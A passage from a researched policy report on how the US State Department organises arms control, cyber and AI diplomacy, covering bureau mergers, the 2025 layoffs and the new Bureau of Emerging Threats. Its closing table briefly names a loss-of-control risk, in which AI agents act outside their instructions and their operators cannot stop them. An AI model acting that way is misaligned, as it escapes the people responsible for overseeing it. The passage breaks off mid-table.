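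For most of this period CDP had no ambassador. Russ Headlee, a career diplomat who had worked for the economic under secretary, ran it as senior bureau official, according to International Telecoms Week's *Russell Headlee*. In November 2025 Rubio delegated several powers to the vacant post of ambassador. PolicyRisk's *Delegation of Authority; Cyberspace and Digital Policy* (2025) summarizes them as approving undersea cables, securing technology supply chains and protecting Americans' data from foreign threats. These powers are significant, but they concern infrastructure and trade more than AI risks.

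Adam Cassady, the nominee for the post, described the bureau in similar terms. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 16 April that CDP secures supply chains, promotes trusted technology, defends an open internet and works for international standards that reflect democratic values and free enterprise (Cassady 2026, *Statement of Adam Cassady*). He mentioned AI once, first in a list of technologies that would shape productivity and military power, and said that the country leading in them would shape the rules of the international system. His prepared statement did not discuss accidents, talks with rivals or limits on military use. At the hearing he also avoided taking a position on selling advanced chips to China, a major AI question in American foreign policy, and said he would "very, very quickly develop" one.

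On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Cassady along with dozens of other nominees. Fick was the only previous ambassador, and the post had been vacant for over 18 months. Nextgov's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026) said Cassady's purview was "not entirely clear" under the new structure, and The Record's *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* raised the same doubt about his influence.

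Congress may give CDP more work on AI, mainly in promoting sales. *S. 4570*, a bill that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved in 2026, would have the bureau run a program to help partner governments buy trusted technology, including AI, from the United States and its allies. A June version, the committee's *S. 4570 Manager's Substitute Amendment*, would let the program support Pax Silica, an international initiative that the State Department leads. The department already has a pilot "concierge" service that helps Pax Silica partners acquire AI hardware and software, as ExecutiveGov reported in February. Pax Silica also promotes cryptographic verification, which uses mathematical proofs to confirm that a system or component is what its supplier claims. Such tools might one day help governments check compliance with an AI agreement, but the initiative's stated purpose for them is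 secure deployment.

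## The merger of the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2025

The department was reorganizing the T family when CDP's security unit moved into it. In July 2025, the department merged ADS, the arms control bureau, with ISN, the nonproliferation bureau, which worked to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The new bureau, ACN, had one assistant secretary instead of two.

The merged bureau, ACN, had no Senate-confirmed head for about its first five months. DiNanno became under secretary in October 2025, according to ICDS. Yeaw (2025) asked senators on 19 November to confirm him as head of ACN, promising in *Opening Statement of Dr. Christopher Yeaw* to be "a clear and unwavering voice for an America First foreign policy". They confirmed him in December by 53 votes to 43, according to *PN499-12*, Congress.wiki's copy of the official nomination record.

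### The money and the missions

DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 24 March that he oversaw five bureaus with a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion. Three were ACN, ET and the political-military bureau, which handles arms sales and military aid. The other two, for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement, had come from elsewhere in the department.

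Almost $9 billion of the $9.1 billion is foreign assistance, such as aid to foreign police and armed forces. DiNanno's rounded figures leave perhaps $100 million to $200 million for the diplomacy itself, and he gave no figure for arms control. The 2025 request for ADS, about $79 million including assistance, is less than 1 percent of the $9.1 billion. ISN's programs would raise ACN's share, but most of the money in the T family has nothing to do with arms control.

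ACN kept verification, while the ADS office that had handled AI moved to ET. The reorganization combined nuclear specialists from two bureaus but separated the people who know how to verify an agreement from those who work on AI.

### Earlier reshuffles

For most of the Cold War, this work belonged to a separate agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which President Kennedy set up in 1961. Thomas Graham, a former acting director of ACDA, told a Senate subcommittee in 2008 why the agency was separate (*National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation*, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2009). He said the State Department's main job is to maintain good relations with other countries, and pressing Pakistan about nuclear weapons or accusing Russia of breaking a treaty can damage those relations. Graham also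 said ACDA had pushed for the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty over the department's strong opposition.

ACDA lost its independence because Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, demanded its dissolution in exchange for a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Golan-Vilella recounts. The department absorbed ACDA in 1999 and created the T under secretary, with separate bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation. Congress added a verification bureau in 2000.

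Under the 1999 settlement, the under secretary was to keep an independent voice at the highest levels of government. Norman Wulf, a former ACDA official who testified with Graham, said this had worked only moderately well under President Clinton and not at all under President George W. Bush. He thought few officials would openly contradict the secretary of state they worked for.

In 2005 the Bush administration merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus to create ISN, and in 2010 the Obama administration moved some of ISN's offices out again. The 2010 change affected fewer than 35 of about 325 employees, but Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, objected to it. He wanted a "wall of separation" between the officials who negotiate agreements and those who verify them, so that the Senate could trust the treaties put before it. ACN does not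 separate these two groups either.

### What happened in 2005

The 2005 merger is the closest precedent because it also put arms control and nonproliferation under one assistant secretary. It began with a 2004 inspection by the department's inspector general, who found unclear lines of authority and unproductive competition among the arms control, nonproliferation and verification bureaus. Nonproliferation staff had too much work, and arms control staff had too little. The inspector general recommended merging those two bureaus and shrinking the verification bureau.

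The department carried out the merger but enlarged the verification bureau, partly because Congress insisted that some offices move there. It promised Congress a better focus on the threats that had emerged since the attacks of 11 September 2001, greater efficiency, fewer managers and an end to overlap.

GAO's *State Department* (2009) concluded that the department could not show it had met all four aims, because it had not defined them clearly or decided how to measure them. The department did open new offices to deal with terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction and to stop illicit shipments, which served the first aim. GAO's staffing figures are mixed evidence on the other three.

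| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Offices and functions | 30 | 26 |
| All staff positions | 440 | 434 |
| Positions in arms control and nonproliferation (ISN in 2008) | 314 | 291 |
| Positions in the verification bureau | 126 | 143 |
| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| Senior executives and the rank just below | 91 | 100 |
| Vacant Foreign Service positions | 8 of 48 | 12 of 43 |

The merger barely reduced the total number of positions. It cut the number of senior executives but added people one rank below them, many of whom also manage offices. A 2006 staffing review found that 14 offices in the two remaining bureaus still overlapped on subjects such as chemical weapons and bioterrorism.

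One senior official defended the merger to GAO by pointing out that it had cut the staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia from 22 people in three offices to four people in one. The cut looked efficient while there was little to negotiate, but within a few years the United States needed negotiators again for New START, which it signed in 2010.

Experts left, including nine of the 14 staff in the office responsible for the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In fiscal 2006, 12 percent of ISN's permanent civil servants left the bureau, compared with a departmental average of about 8 percent. GAO said only that a lack of confidence in the reorganization may have contributed to the departures. Andrew Semmel, who helped carry out the merger, testified that it cut permanent positions by about 16 percent, but GAO's figures show a drop of 11 percent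 by 2008.

The way the department handled the merger probably did as much harm as the new structure. According to Boese's *State Department Announces Reorganization*, it opened ISN on 13 September 2005 although Senator Joe Biden still had a hold on the plan, a request for delay that administrations usually respect. Dean Rust, a nonproliferation official who retired later that month, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok* that three of the new offices had no employees on opening day. Four political appointees then filled the posts in secret. They picked people who were not career civil servants from the two bureaus to head five of the 12 offices, passing over officers with more than 20 years' experience.

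Rust had worked in the nonproliferation bureau and took its side, but Semmel, one of the four appointees on the other side, confirmed much of his account. Semmel told senators that the appointees had only "dim knowledge" of the department's personnel systems and that almost all of ISN's leaders came from the arms control bureau, which the inspector general had found underemployed.

Rust also disputed the inspector general's diagnosis. He thought the bureaus fought because the arms control and verification bureaus kept intruding on nonproliferation work, and because John Bolton, then the under secretary, encouraged them. He did not think a different structure would have solved that. John Wolf, who had led the nonproliferation bureau, likewise said that what mattered was "who the captain is and who's got the helm".

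GAO identified eight practices that help a merger succeed, such as setting measurable goals and involving employees. It found that the department had generally followed one, partly followed two and not followed the other five. The department accepted these findings in 2009 and said it would use the practices in future reorganizations. DiNanno's 2026 testimony about the latest merger listed results but no goals to measure them against.

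### Three views of ACN, and its record

DiNanno called the merger "long overdue". He said that the old bureaus "were often at odds with each other" and that their work was now integrated. His complaint is credible, since inspectors had found a similar problem in 2004, and Schwartz and Wier, who had inside knowledge of ISN, thought the division between the bureaus was hard to justify. Both bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs, and American officials struggled to explain the difference to foreign counterparts. But merging bureaus does not automatically remove such overlap, and the 2005 merger left much of it in place.

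The results DiNanno listed do not show that ACN has done better. They include:

- one agreement on civil nuclear cooperation brought into force, and five more negotiated
- over 100 formal requests to other governments to stop shipments that could help produce illicit missiles
- twice as many visa denials to protect sensitive technology, a figure that covers all of 2025 and so includes the months before the merger

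These are real accomplishments, but almost all of them continue ISN's old work. None obviously required arms control and nonproliferation to be in the same bureau. DiNanno's one example of ACN working with another bureau was a change to the drone export rules, made with the political-military bureau, which was already in the T family before the merger.

ACN has achieved less on arms control. New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement. DiNanno argued that the treaty allowed no further extension and was flawed because it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and all of China's. He claimed "significant progress" in engaging other nuclear powers, but on 1 May Yeaw said the United States was still "seeking willing partners" for new agreements (Yeaw, 2026, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*). In August, Yeaw defended American preparations to resume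 nuclear explosive tests while pursuing arms control (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

The Arms Control Association saw the merger as another loss of capacity. In its *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025), director Daryl Kimball wrote that American arms control had always relied on a small group of experts, which the government had been shrinking since the Cold War. He reported that current and former officials expected the larger T family to leave senior leaders less time for arms control, and feared that cuts and retirements would drain the expertise they relied on.

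Part of this is easy to confirm, since there is one fewer assistant secretary and DiNanno told senators that arms control was "only one part of my portfolio". The broader claim is harder to prove because ACN's nonproliferation work has evidently continued, and the lack of new treaties is weak evidence about the bureau when Russia and China may not want any.

ACN can also still do public compliance work. In February 2026, Yeaw went to Geneva with what he called newly declassified details of a Chinese underground nuclear test, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). But a bureau needs far fewer specialists to make an accusation than to negotiate and monitor an agreement, and Rust warned in 2006 that the damage from losing experts builds up slowly. It is too early to dismiss the association's concern after only a year, especially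 because the department laid off staff in the same month as the merger.

Schwartz and Wier took a position between the two. They wrote in June 2025 that having one assistant secretary instead of two would not undermine the work, and that funding and staff would matter much more. The experience of 2005 supports them, since the worst damage then came from losing staff.

Schwartz and Wier's other argument, that a larger T with roughly twice the staff and more aid to offer could gain influence, has yet to be demonstrated. DiNanno's testimony gives no example of T using aid to win a concession on arms control or nonproliferation. It covers drug seizures, cartel prosecutions and terrorist designations at length. This suggests that T could become more powerful within the department while arms control became less important within T, a problem Schwartz and Wier did not discuss.

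### An AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons

DiNanno's description of ACN mentions AI only as a verification tool, because threats from AI belong to ET. ACN wants to use AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which binds 189 countries but has no independent body to inspect them. In November 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) described this as the treaty's fatal gap.

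Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors* reports that President Trump made the proposal at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, when he said his administration would lead the way on an AI system to verify the treaty, and that State Department officials in Geneva later described specific uses for it. Malone News is a personal newsletter and a weak source on diplomacy, but DiNanno's testimony confirms the outline. In March 2026 he said ACN was trying to make the president's idea a reality "in the very near term". He did not name a design, a partner government or a date.

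The newsletter proposes its own design for such a system. Software would search public genetic databases for signs of engineering, and would search scientific papers and patents for research heading toward dangerous capabilities. It would also look for suspicious patterns in orders for synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment, and in the funding behind them. Sensors would monitor air and water, and epidemic models would help distinguish a natural outbreak from an attack.

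A system like this could produce useful leads, but they would not prove that a country had broken the treaty. Much of the equipment that could make a biological weapon also makes vaccines, so someone would still have to visit the site or question the government, and the BWC has no inspectors to follow up on the leads. A state with a secret program could also keep its research out of public databases. Other countries would have to trust the software, which would be difficult if the United States built it and controlled the data.

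The proposal would use AI to enforce a rule about biological weapons. It would place no limits on AI, so it is not an AI risk reduction measure in its own right. It is still related to AI risk because AI could help people develop these weapons. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover risks that AI makes possible. If ACN persuaded other governments to accept evidence from an AI system, its staff would also gain experience that might help them verify an agreement on AI.

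DiNanno told senators that arms control without verification and enforcement offers only "the illusion of security". This general standard makes an AI agreement less likely in the meantime, because nobody yet knows how to verify most limits on AI. It also leaves less room than Stewart's approach did for states to start by agreeing on what behavior is harmful.

### H.R. 5247 and the future of the structure

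A secretary of state decided to create ACN, and a later secretary could reverse that decision, much as the Obama administration partly reversed the 2005 merger. A statute would make that harder. *H. R. 5247* (2025), which Representative Keith Self introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 10 September 2025, would require the department to have a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation led by an assistant secretary. It would also write the rest of the new T family into law.

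The bill would give ACN a weaker statutory basis than the other four bureaus. It has separate funding provisions for those four but none for ACN, which would have to rely on the under secretary's general authorization. It lists specific duties for the heads of the counterterrorism, narcotics and emerging threats bureaus, but not for the head of ACN. It would also rename DiNanno's post "Under Secretary for International Security Affairs", dropping arms control from the title while keeping it among the duties.

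The bill does more for verification. It defines ACN's work as verification and compliance, words that the department removed from the arms control bureau's name in 2023, although the under secretary would decide what that meant in practice. Laws that refer to the old assistant secretaries, including the one for verification and compliance, would apply to the head of ACN, which should keep the duties Congress gave those posts from lapsing.

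The bill would assign AI to ET, along with lethal autonomous weapons and other military uses of new technology. It would therefore make the separation between verification and AI permanent, or at least hard for a later secretary to undo. The bill does not require the two bureaus to work together on verifying AI agreements.

Schwartz and Wier had urged Congress to put the organization of security assistance into law and to ask how the department would keep its arms control experts. The bill, as introduced, would put much of that organization into law, but it sets no minimum staff for ACN and requires no report on the expertise ACN has kept. Any provisions not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 would need a new bill in the next Congress, which Democrats won control of in November 2026.

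## The staff cuts of July 2025

On Friday 11 July 2025 the State Department sent layoff notices to 1,353 employees, and its new structure took effect the following Monday. Some offices therefore lost people just as they were due to take on new work. The department chose which positions to cut office by office, so it could lay off one of its few specialists in a subject without comparing that person with anyone else.

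### How the department chose positions

Under the usual rules for a reduction in force, an employee whose position is eliminated may still keep a job. The agency sorts employees into groups that compete for the remaining positions and ranks the members of each group. Under the department's rules for the Foreign Service, which dated from the mid-1990s, officers of the same grade and specialty competed worldwide and earned points for length of service, languages, selection panel results and veteran status. An expert whose office closed could therefore stay by outranking a colleague elsewhere.

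In June 2025 the department rewrote these rules so that officers competed only within the office where they worked. The changes created nearly 800 new "competitive areas", according to Government Executive's *State Department lays off 1,350 employees* (2025). The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, then surveyed 194 Foreign Service officers, about four in five of those who had received notices. It reported in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that 118 of them, or 61 percent, were the only members of their competition groups, so ranking could not protect them. Most of the others were in groups of two to four, and the department usually laid off the whole group.

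The department decided whom to lay off based on where people worked on 29 May, the day Rubio signed the final plan. Some officers lost their jobs although they had been in the United States for only a few days around that date. Civil servants had little chance of avoiding the layoffs by changing offices. According to a letter to Rubio from senators, published by Sen. Duckworth's office, the department was blocking them from moving to positions for which it had already selected them.

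Officials later gave Congress conflicting explanations, which House Democrats collected in a letter from Rep. Bera's office (2026). Deputy Secretary Michael Rigas testified on 15 July that the people who remained had ranked higher on tenure, experience and skills. The next day Assistant Secretary José Cunningham testified, "We did not look at names," and said the department had looked at which positions it needed.

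AFSA's survey supports Cunningham, though AFSA is suing over the layoffs and did not survey civil servants, who received four-fifths of the notices. One civil servant, a scientist with a doctorate who advised on chemical and biological weapons, described the same pattern anonymously in The Foreign Service Journal. The adviser wrote that equivalent offices in the same bureau had lost nobody, not even staff still on probation.

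### The court cases

Unions, nonprofits and local governments sued in April 2025 to stop the layoffs and reorganizations that President Trump had ordered across the government. In May Judge Susan Illston, of the federal district court in San Francisco, blocked them with an injunction. She reasoned that Congress creates agencies and gives them duties by law, so a president needs Congress's cooperation to reorganize them on a large scale. The State Department continued to prepare its layoffs, and the unions went back to court. In June Illston confirmed that her order covered the department's plan (Serbu, 2025, *State department blocked from 15% workforce reduction, judge clarifies*).

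The Supreme Court lifted the injunction on 8 July. Its order said the government was likely to show that Trump's instructions to agencies were lawful, according to MS NOW's *Supreme Court grants Trump appeal to lift order*. The justices expressed "no view on the legality" of any agency's own plan, including the State Department's. With the injunction lifted, the department sent the layoff notices three days later. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, warning that it would be hard to decide the case in any meaningful way after the changes had happened.

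The department put most of the civil servants on paid leave for 60 days and the Foreign Service officers for 120. Most of the civil servants lost their jobs in September. The officers were due to leave in November, but by then the government had shut down for lack of funding. The law that ended the shutdown prohibited agencies from spending money on any step of a layoff, including sending notices, until after 30 January 2026, as Roll Call (2025) reported.

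The department argued that the ban did not apply because it had started its layoffs before the shutdown. On 2 December it told more than 250 employees that they would lose their jobs on 5 December, but Illston stopped it. In January, however, she decided that the July notices could stand, which she called "a very close call", according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Layoff Notices Can Remain in Effect, Judge Says* (2026).

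On 5 May 2026 the department dismissed nearly 250 Foreign Service officers, ten months after giving them notice. More than 20 civil servants lost their jobs the same day, according to AFGE, the union for the department's civil servants. The union was still seeking reinstatement for its members.

The original lawsuit was also still open when AFSA (2026) updated its list of cases on 24 March. By then, an appeals court had thrown out the May 2025 injunction, and most of the laid-off civil servants had been gone for six months. In September 2026 the government settled a separate case by canceling 4,200 layoffs from the time of the shutdown. *Federal worker unions get shutdown settlement win over Trump* (2026), an article in the labor-movement paper People's World, does not include the State Department in its list of agencies, so the settlement probably does not help the people the department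 laid off in July 2025.

### Reconciling the totals

The 1,353 notices went to 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State Department lays off over 1,300 employees under Trump administration plan*. The total, which most news reports round to 1,350, is about 7 percent of the department's US-based staff of just over 18,700.

The department's May target of 3,448 people, or 18 percent, was much higher because it included voluntary departures. CBS News broke it down into 1,873 layoffs and 1,575 voluntary departures. The department laid off 520 fewer people than it had planned.

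On 11 July the department told its staff that the total reduction would be nearly 3,000. Kingston (2025), in *State Department cuts broader than anticipated, include diplomatic security*, reported for ABC News that this figure includes voluntary departures as well as layoffs. Subtracting the layoffs leaves roughly 1,600 people who chose to leave. The total is about 16 percent of US-based staff, somewhat short of the target.

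Later figures cover longer periods or different groups. In March 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press report that more than 3,800 employees had left since Trump took office, including ordinary retirements. Hansler's *As global crises multiply*, from CNN, cited AFSA's estimate that roughly 2,000 Foreign Service officers left in 2025. These figures overlap with the earlier ones, so they cannot be added to them.

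### Losses in the arms control and technology offices

The American Foreign Service Association says the department has been unwilling to share its data on the layoffs. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's where the State Department is planning its layoffs and changes* (2025) lists the planned cuts for each under secretary's family of offices. Evidence about individual offices comes mostly from unnamed officials and people who lost their jobs.

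FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated* and Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* add to Cybersecurity Dive's reporting on the technology offices. On arms control, the most specific account by a named person is The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025), by Mark Goodman, who had retired in February after 30 years in nuclear policy at the department. NPR interviewed laid-off Asia specialists for *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025), published by Michigan Public.

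| Office or group | Reported loss | Source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDP | Nine to 11 people, including five of the eight on bilateral and regional affairs | Cybersecurity Dive, from three unnamed people; Nextgov/FCW also has about five from that team | Fairly high |
| S/TECH | All five civil servants | Cybersecurity Dive, from three unnamed people | Fairly high |
| Science and technology cooperation | About 17 people, including contractors | FedScoop, from two people who lost their jobs | High for the closure, moderate for the number |
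| T family | 141 layoffs and 104 voluntary departures, about 22 percent | Nextgov/FCW, from the department's documents | High as a plan, unknown as a result |
| ADS and ISN | No total; the whole office for multilateral disarmament and ISN's policy coordination office | Goodman in The Steady State | Moderate |
| One office for nonproliferation of weapons of mass destruction | Nearly all working-level federal positions | An anonymous former employee in The Foreign Service Journal | Low to moderate |
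| China specialists | No total; the top experts on the South China Sea and their office | NPR, on Michigan Public | High for the closure, unknown for the number |

The planned cut in the T family was deeper than the 18 percent planned for US-based staff as a whole, but it is a poor guide to what happened in any one bureau. AFSA found seven offices elsewhere in the department that lost substantial numbers of Foreign Service staff even though the notice to Congress had marked them for "No Significant Change." No reliable figure exists for how many people ADS and ISN lost, and one can't be derived from the T family numbers, which also cover other bureaus.

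Goodman called the closure of the disarmament office a surprise. He wrote that the Conference on Disarmament and the UN's disarmament bodies would keep meeting, but that nobody with the necessary experience would be left to guide American participation. He had retired before the layoffs and was writing for a group of former officials that opposes much of what the administration does, but he knew these offices well and specified which ones had closed.

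The most senior person in CDP to receive a notice was Liesyl Franz, the deputy assistant secretary for international cyberspace security, who had more than 20 years of experience in cyber policy. Her dismissal was not final in July, because she could appeal it as a member of the senior executive ranks, and Nextgov/FCW's sources disagreed about whether she had been dismissed or put on leave. If she did leave, the cyber diplomats moved to ET without the person who had led them.

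The loss of China expertise has the weakest connection with AI. The closed office dealt with Southeast Asian governments and with China's conduct in the South China Sea, and NPR did not report that anyone in it had worked on AI. The department lost knowledge about China when the office closed, but we can infer little from the closure about who was left to hold AI talks with Beijing.

### How five layoffs can remove a function

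The department laid off S/TECH's five civil servants. They were fewer than one in 200 of the people it dismissed, but the office was so small that a few layoffs could remove most of its expertise. Employees had expected S/TECH's positions to move to CDP along with its work. One of FedScoop's sources said that most of the office's subject experts lost their jobs instead. A former official told Nextgov/FCW that CDP had been due to receive AI specialists and scientists with doctorates who worked on quantum computing.

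It also mattered that these five were civil servants. Foreign Service officers change jobs every two or three years, while civil servants may stay in one job through several administrations, so they are often the ones who remember what another government agreed to and who to call there. "We keep the train running while everyone rotates," one of the laid-off Asia specialists told NPR. Some Foreign Service officers remained in S/TECH after 11 July, but they would normally have moved on within a few years.

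A careful handover could have limited the damage. In the science and technology cooperation office, some employees who expected to be laid off had been passing their work to colleagues in other units. On 11 July they learned that some of those colleagues were losing their jobs too. The department asked employees who received notices to send their teams a "brief update" on their projects, and they lost access to their email and shared drives by 5 p.m. that day.

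CDP's losses were concentrated in the team that kept up its contacts with governments in individual countries and regions. A Foreign Service officer whose office is not named wrote in The Foreign Service Journal about leading the department's engagement with Britain, Ireland and France on quantum technology, AI and biotechnology, and then receiving a layoff notice. When such an officer leaves, the partner governments can still talk to a U.S. embassy, but they lose the American official who knew the subject and what the two sides had already discussed.

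The department can rebuild a function that it has formally kept, and the CDP office that took over S/TECH's subjects was hiring in 2026. But new staff need time to learn the work and get to know their foreign counterparts, and most of the people who could have taught them have left.

### The department's defense and Merry Walker's account

A State Department spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had "tailored" the layoffs "to preserve critical core functions". The spokesperson said that work on security, consular services and regional desks would not suffer, and that the department was keeping mission-critical work and personnel by moving them to other offices.

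Merry Walker, a Foreign Service officer who had worked in S/TECH, gave FedScoop a different account. She had seen the logic of reorganizing because the department's science and technology offices did some of the same work, but the department's choice of positions to cut surprised her. It laid off AI teams although the administration called AI a priority and was about to publish an AI Action Plan, which she expected to include international strategies. She said that to carry out White House policy, "you need to have the operational staff".

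Walker is a credible critic because she accepted part of the case for the reorganization and had worked on detail at the White House at the start of Trump's second term. Her account is compatible with much of the department's statement. The spokesperson did not list technology among the types of work the department would protect, unless AI counts as security. But the two accounts conflict over personnel. The department did not keep most of the S/TECH experts who worked on AI. If their work was mission-critical, the department lost staff it needed, and if it was not, the layoffs are hard to square with the administration's own priorities.

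A defender of the cuts could reply that a few specialists in Washington matter less than the department's thousands of generalists, who can learn a new subject. The Foreign Service normally works this way, and generalists may be enough to deliver a message about AI to another government. The argument is less convincing when they must judge whether a foreign proposal on AI is technically sound.

### Rehiring and the first year of evidence

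The department was preparing to take on a new class of Foreign Service officers in September 2025, less than two months after the layoffs. An employee in its personnel office told Government Executive that the department could have reassigned the existing officers instead. AFSA (2026) said that the department was still recruiting when it dismissed the last group in May 2026. Hiring new officers increases the number of staff but does not replace a particular expert in AI or verification. The hiring also undermines the argument that the department had too many people, though not that it had too many offices.

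Maryum Saifee, an Arabic speaker who had served in Baghdad, said that she and other officers on leave volunteered for the evacuation task force when war broke out with Iran, but that the department turned them down. Defense One's *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price* (2026) reported her remarks from a July 2026 event marking a year since the layoffs. Other speakers at the event said that having fewer career diplomats was hampering the negotiations to end the war.

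The department's spokesperson replied that the layoffs had not had "any negative impact" on its ability to plan and respond, and that the department now worked faster. As evidence, it cited its response to a hurricane in the Caribbean and its work to uphold a ceasefire between Cambodia and Thailand. None of the examples from either side concerns AI. Responding to a crisis also takes different skills from negotiating rules or keeping a channel open with a rival, and a loss of expertise in that slower work would take longer to show.

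Cole Donovan, who had spent ten years in the science and technology cooperation office, led an anonymous exit survey of departing staff for the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research group. In its call for responses, *State Department Technical Diplomacy Debrief*, the federation asked which policy processes worked, which failed and why. Donovan planned to share the findings in August 2025, but the federation does not appear to have published them.

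Official figures do not show how many AI specialists remain at the State Department. GAO has compiled data on the people who joined and left each major agency in 2025, but its figures cover the department as a whole. In their May 2026 letter, House Democrats asked whether the department had later needed any of the positions it abolished and, if so, whether it had offered them to the Foreign Service officers who used to hold them. They asked for answers by 8 June.

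H.R. 9730, a bill that Representative Don Beyer promoted at the anniversary event, would let Foreign Service officers who were forced out or retired after 20 January 2025 return without retaking the entrance exams. It covers only the Foreign Service, so it would not help the five civil servants from S/TECH. Another bill, the Protecting America's Diplomatic Workforce Act, would restore the old layoff rules and write them into law.

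## The Bureau of Emerging Threats

When Rubio announced the Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) in April 2025, the department said little about what the bureau would do. For about eight months after the July reorganization, ET was staffed and working but had not formally launched. The department notified Congress of the bureau's creation on Friday 20 March 2026, and officials described it to a reporter the following Monday, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*.

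ABA Banking Journal's *State Department launches bureau to tackle cybersecurity, AI risks* (2026) reported on 24 March that the department had not officially announced the Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET), although a page on its website placed ET under the under secretary for arms control. DiNanno, who holds that post, gave a much fuller account of the bureau in Senate testimony the same day.

The United States and Israel had begun military action against Iran about a month earlier, and American investigators were looking into a suspected pro-Iranian hack of Stryker, a medical technology company. Officials told ABC News that ET would concentrate on Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist organizations. The bureau's approach to AI also focuses on adversaries.

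### Five offices

ET has five offices. DiNanno described its work by subject, not by office, so the right-hand column of this table is partly inference.

| Office | Probable work |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Disrupting and deterring foreign cyberattacks, together with CDP |
| Critical Infrastructure Security | Protecting undersea cables and pipelines |
| Disruptive Technology | Countering malicious uses of AI and quantum computing |
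| Space Security | Countering weapons in space and Chinese space facilities in other countries |
| Threat Assessment | Identifying future threats |

Much of this work predates the bureau. The cyber specialists came from CDP, and the work on military AI and space security came from the arms control bureau's Office of Emerging Security Challenges. The threat assessment office fits DiNanno's promise that ET would be "anticipatory". But the department already has an intelligence bureau, INR, so the new office will have to offer something INR does not, such as advice on which diplomatic response suits a threat.

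If the table is right, AI shares an office with quantum computing. The launch reports do not mention the separate teams for AI and autonomous weapons that the department planned in May 2025. Those teams may exist inside the Office of Disruptive Technology. Their size matters more than where they sit in the organization chart, but the department did not disclose it.

### Leadership, staff and money

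Anny Vu, a career diplomat, leads ET as senior bureau official, the title for someone who runs a bureau without Senate confirmation. She had recently run the embassy in Beijing as chargé d'affaires while there was no ambassador, which is useful experience for a bureau so concerned with China. JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* names two other leaders. Jan Piechowski had overseen public diplomacy in the Western Hemisphere, and Mary Bischoping had been responsible for Afghanistan and Pakistan.

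None of these earlier posts was in technology or arms control. This matters less if the leaders have strong specialists under them, and a generalist may be better at getting the regional bureaus to cooperate. But the leaders of ET therefore depend heavily on their staff for technical judgment, and the department laid off many of its technology experts in July 2025.

ET does not appear to have a nominee for a Senate-confirmed head. AFSA's (2026) list of senior posts, updated on 4 June, has no entry for an assistant secretary for emerging threats, though it includes vacant posts at several other bureaus. The union's list is unofficial and may have omitted a new post. For now, Vu formally ranks below Yeaw, the confirmed assistant secretary who heads ACN.

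The department gave no budget or staffing figures at the launch, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. DiNanno gave a $9.1 billion total for his five bureaus but did not say how much of it goes to ET.

The nearest guide to the staff ET needs is a plan from the first Trump administration for a Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies. According to the Arms Control Association, that bureau would have had 80 full-time employees and a budget of $20.8 million. Its staff would have come from the cyber coordinator's office, which CDP later replaced, and the Office of Emerging Security Challenges, which ET has now absorbed. ET also covers undersea infrastructure, so it would probably need at least as many people to do the job properly, but whether it has that many is unknown.

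### What the AI mandate covers

DiNanno told senators that ET "leads the Department in mitigating AI-related threats to national security". His two examples were promoting American AI security as "the international gold standard" and imposing costs on adversaries who use AI systems maliciously.

He did not define AI security. The term usually means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and manipulation, for instance by stopping an intruder from copying a model or corrupting its training data. To make an American approach the international standard, diplomats would have to persuade other governments to write it into their rules or purchasing requirements. This could reduce risk, since a partner's badly protected model is also a target for its allies' adversaries. The diplomatic effort could also become a sales pitch for American products, especially under an administration that wants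 to export them.

Penalizing attackers is an established practice in cyber diplomacy. A government works out who carried out an attack, asks allies to join in condemning it, and may add sanctions, visa bans or expulsions. David Small, a board member of the security company Xcape, told Computer Weekly that the backgrounds of ET's leaders suggested a focus on sanctions and treaty-writing rather than technical repairs. With AI, attribution will often be the hard part, because investigators must show both who was responsible and that AI was involved.

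Both examples assume an adversary with bad intentions. AI risks can be divided into four kinds, and such adversaries are the source of only one.

| Risk | Example | Place in DiNanno's account |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile use | A state uses AI to find and attack weak points in a power grid | Named as ET's work |
| Accident | A military system mistakes a civilian aircraft for a missile | Not named |
| Loss of control | A country's own AI agents act outside their instructions and their operators cannot stop them | Not named |
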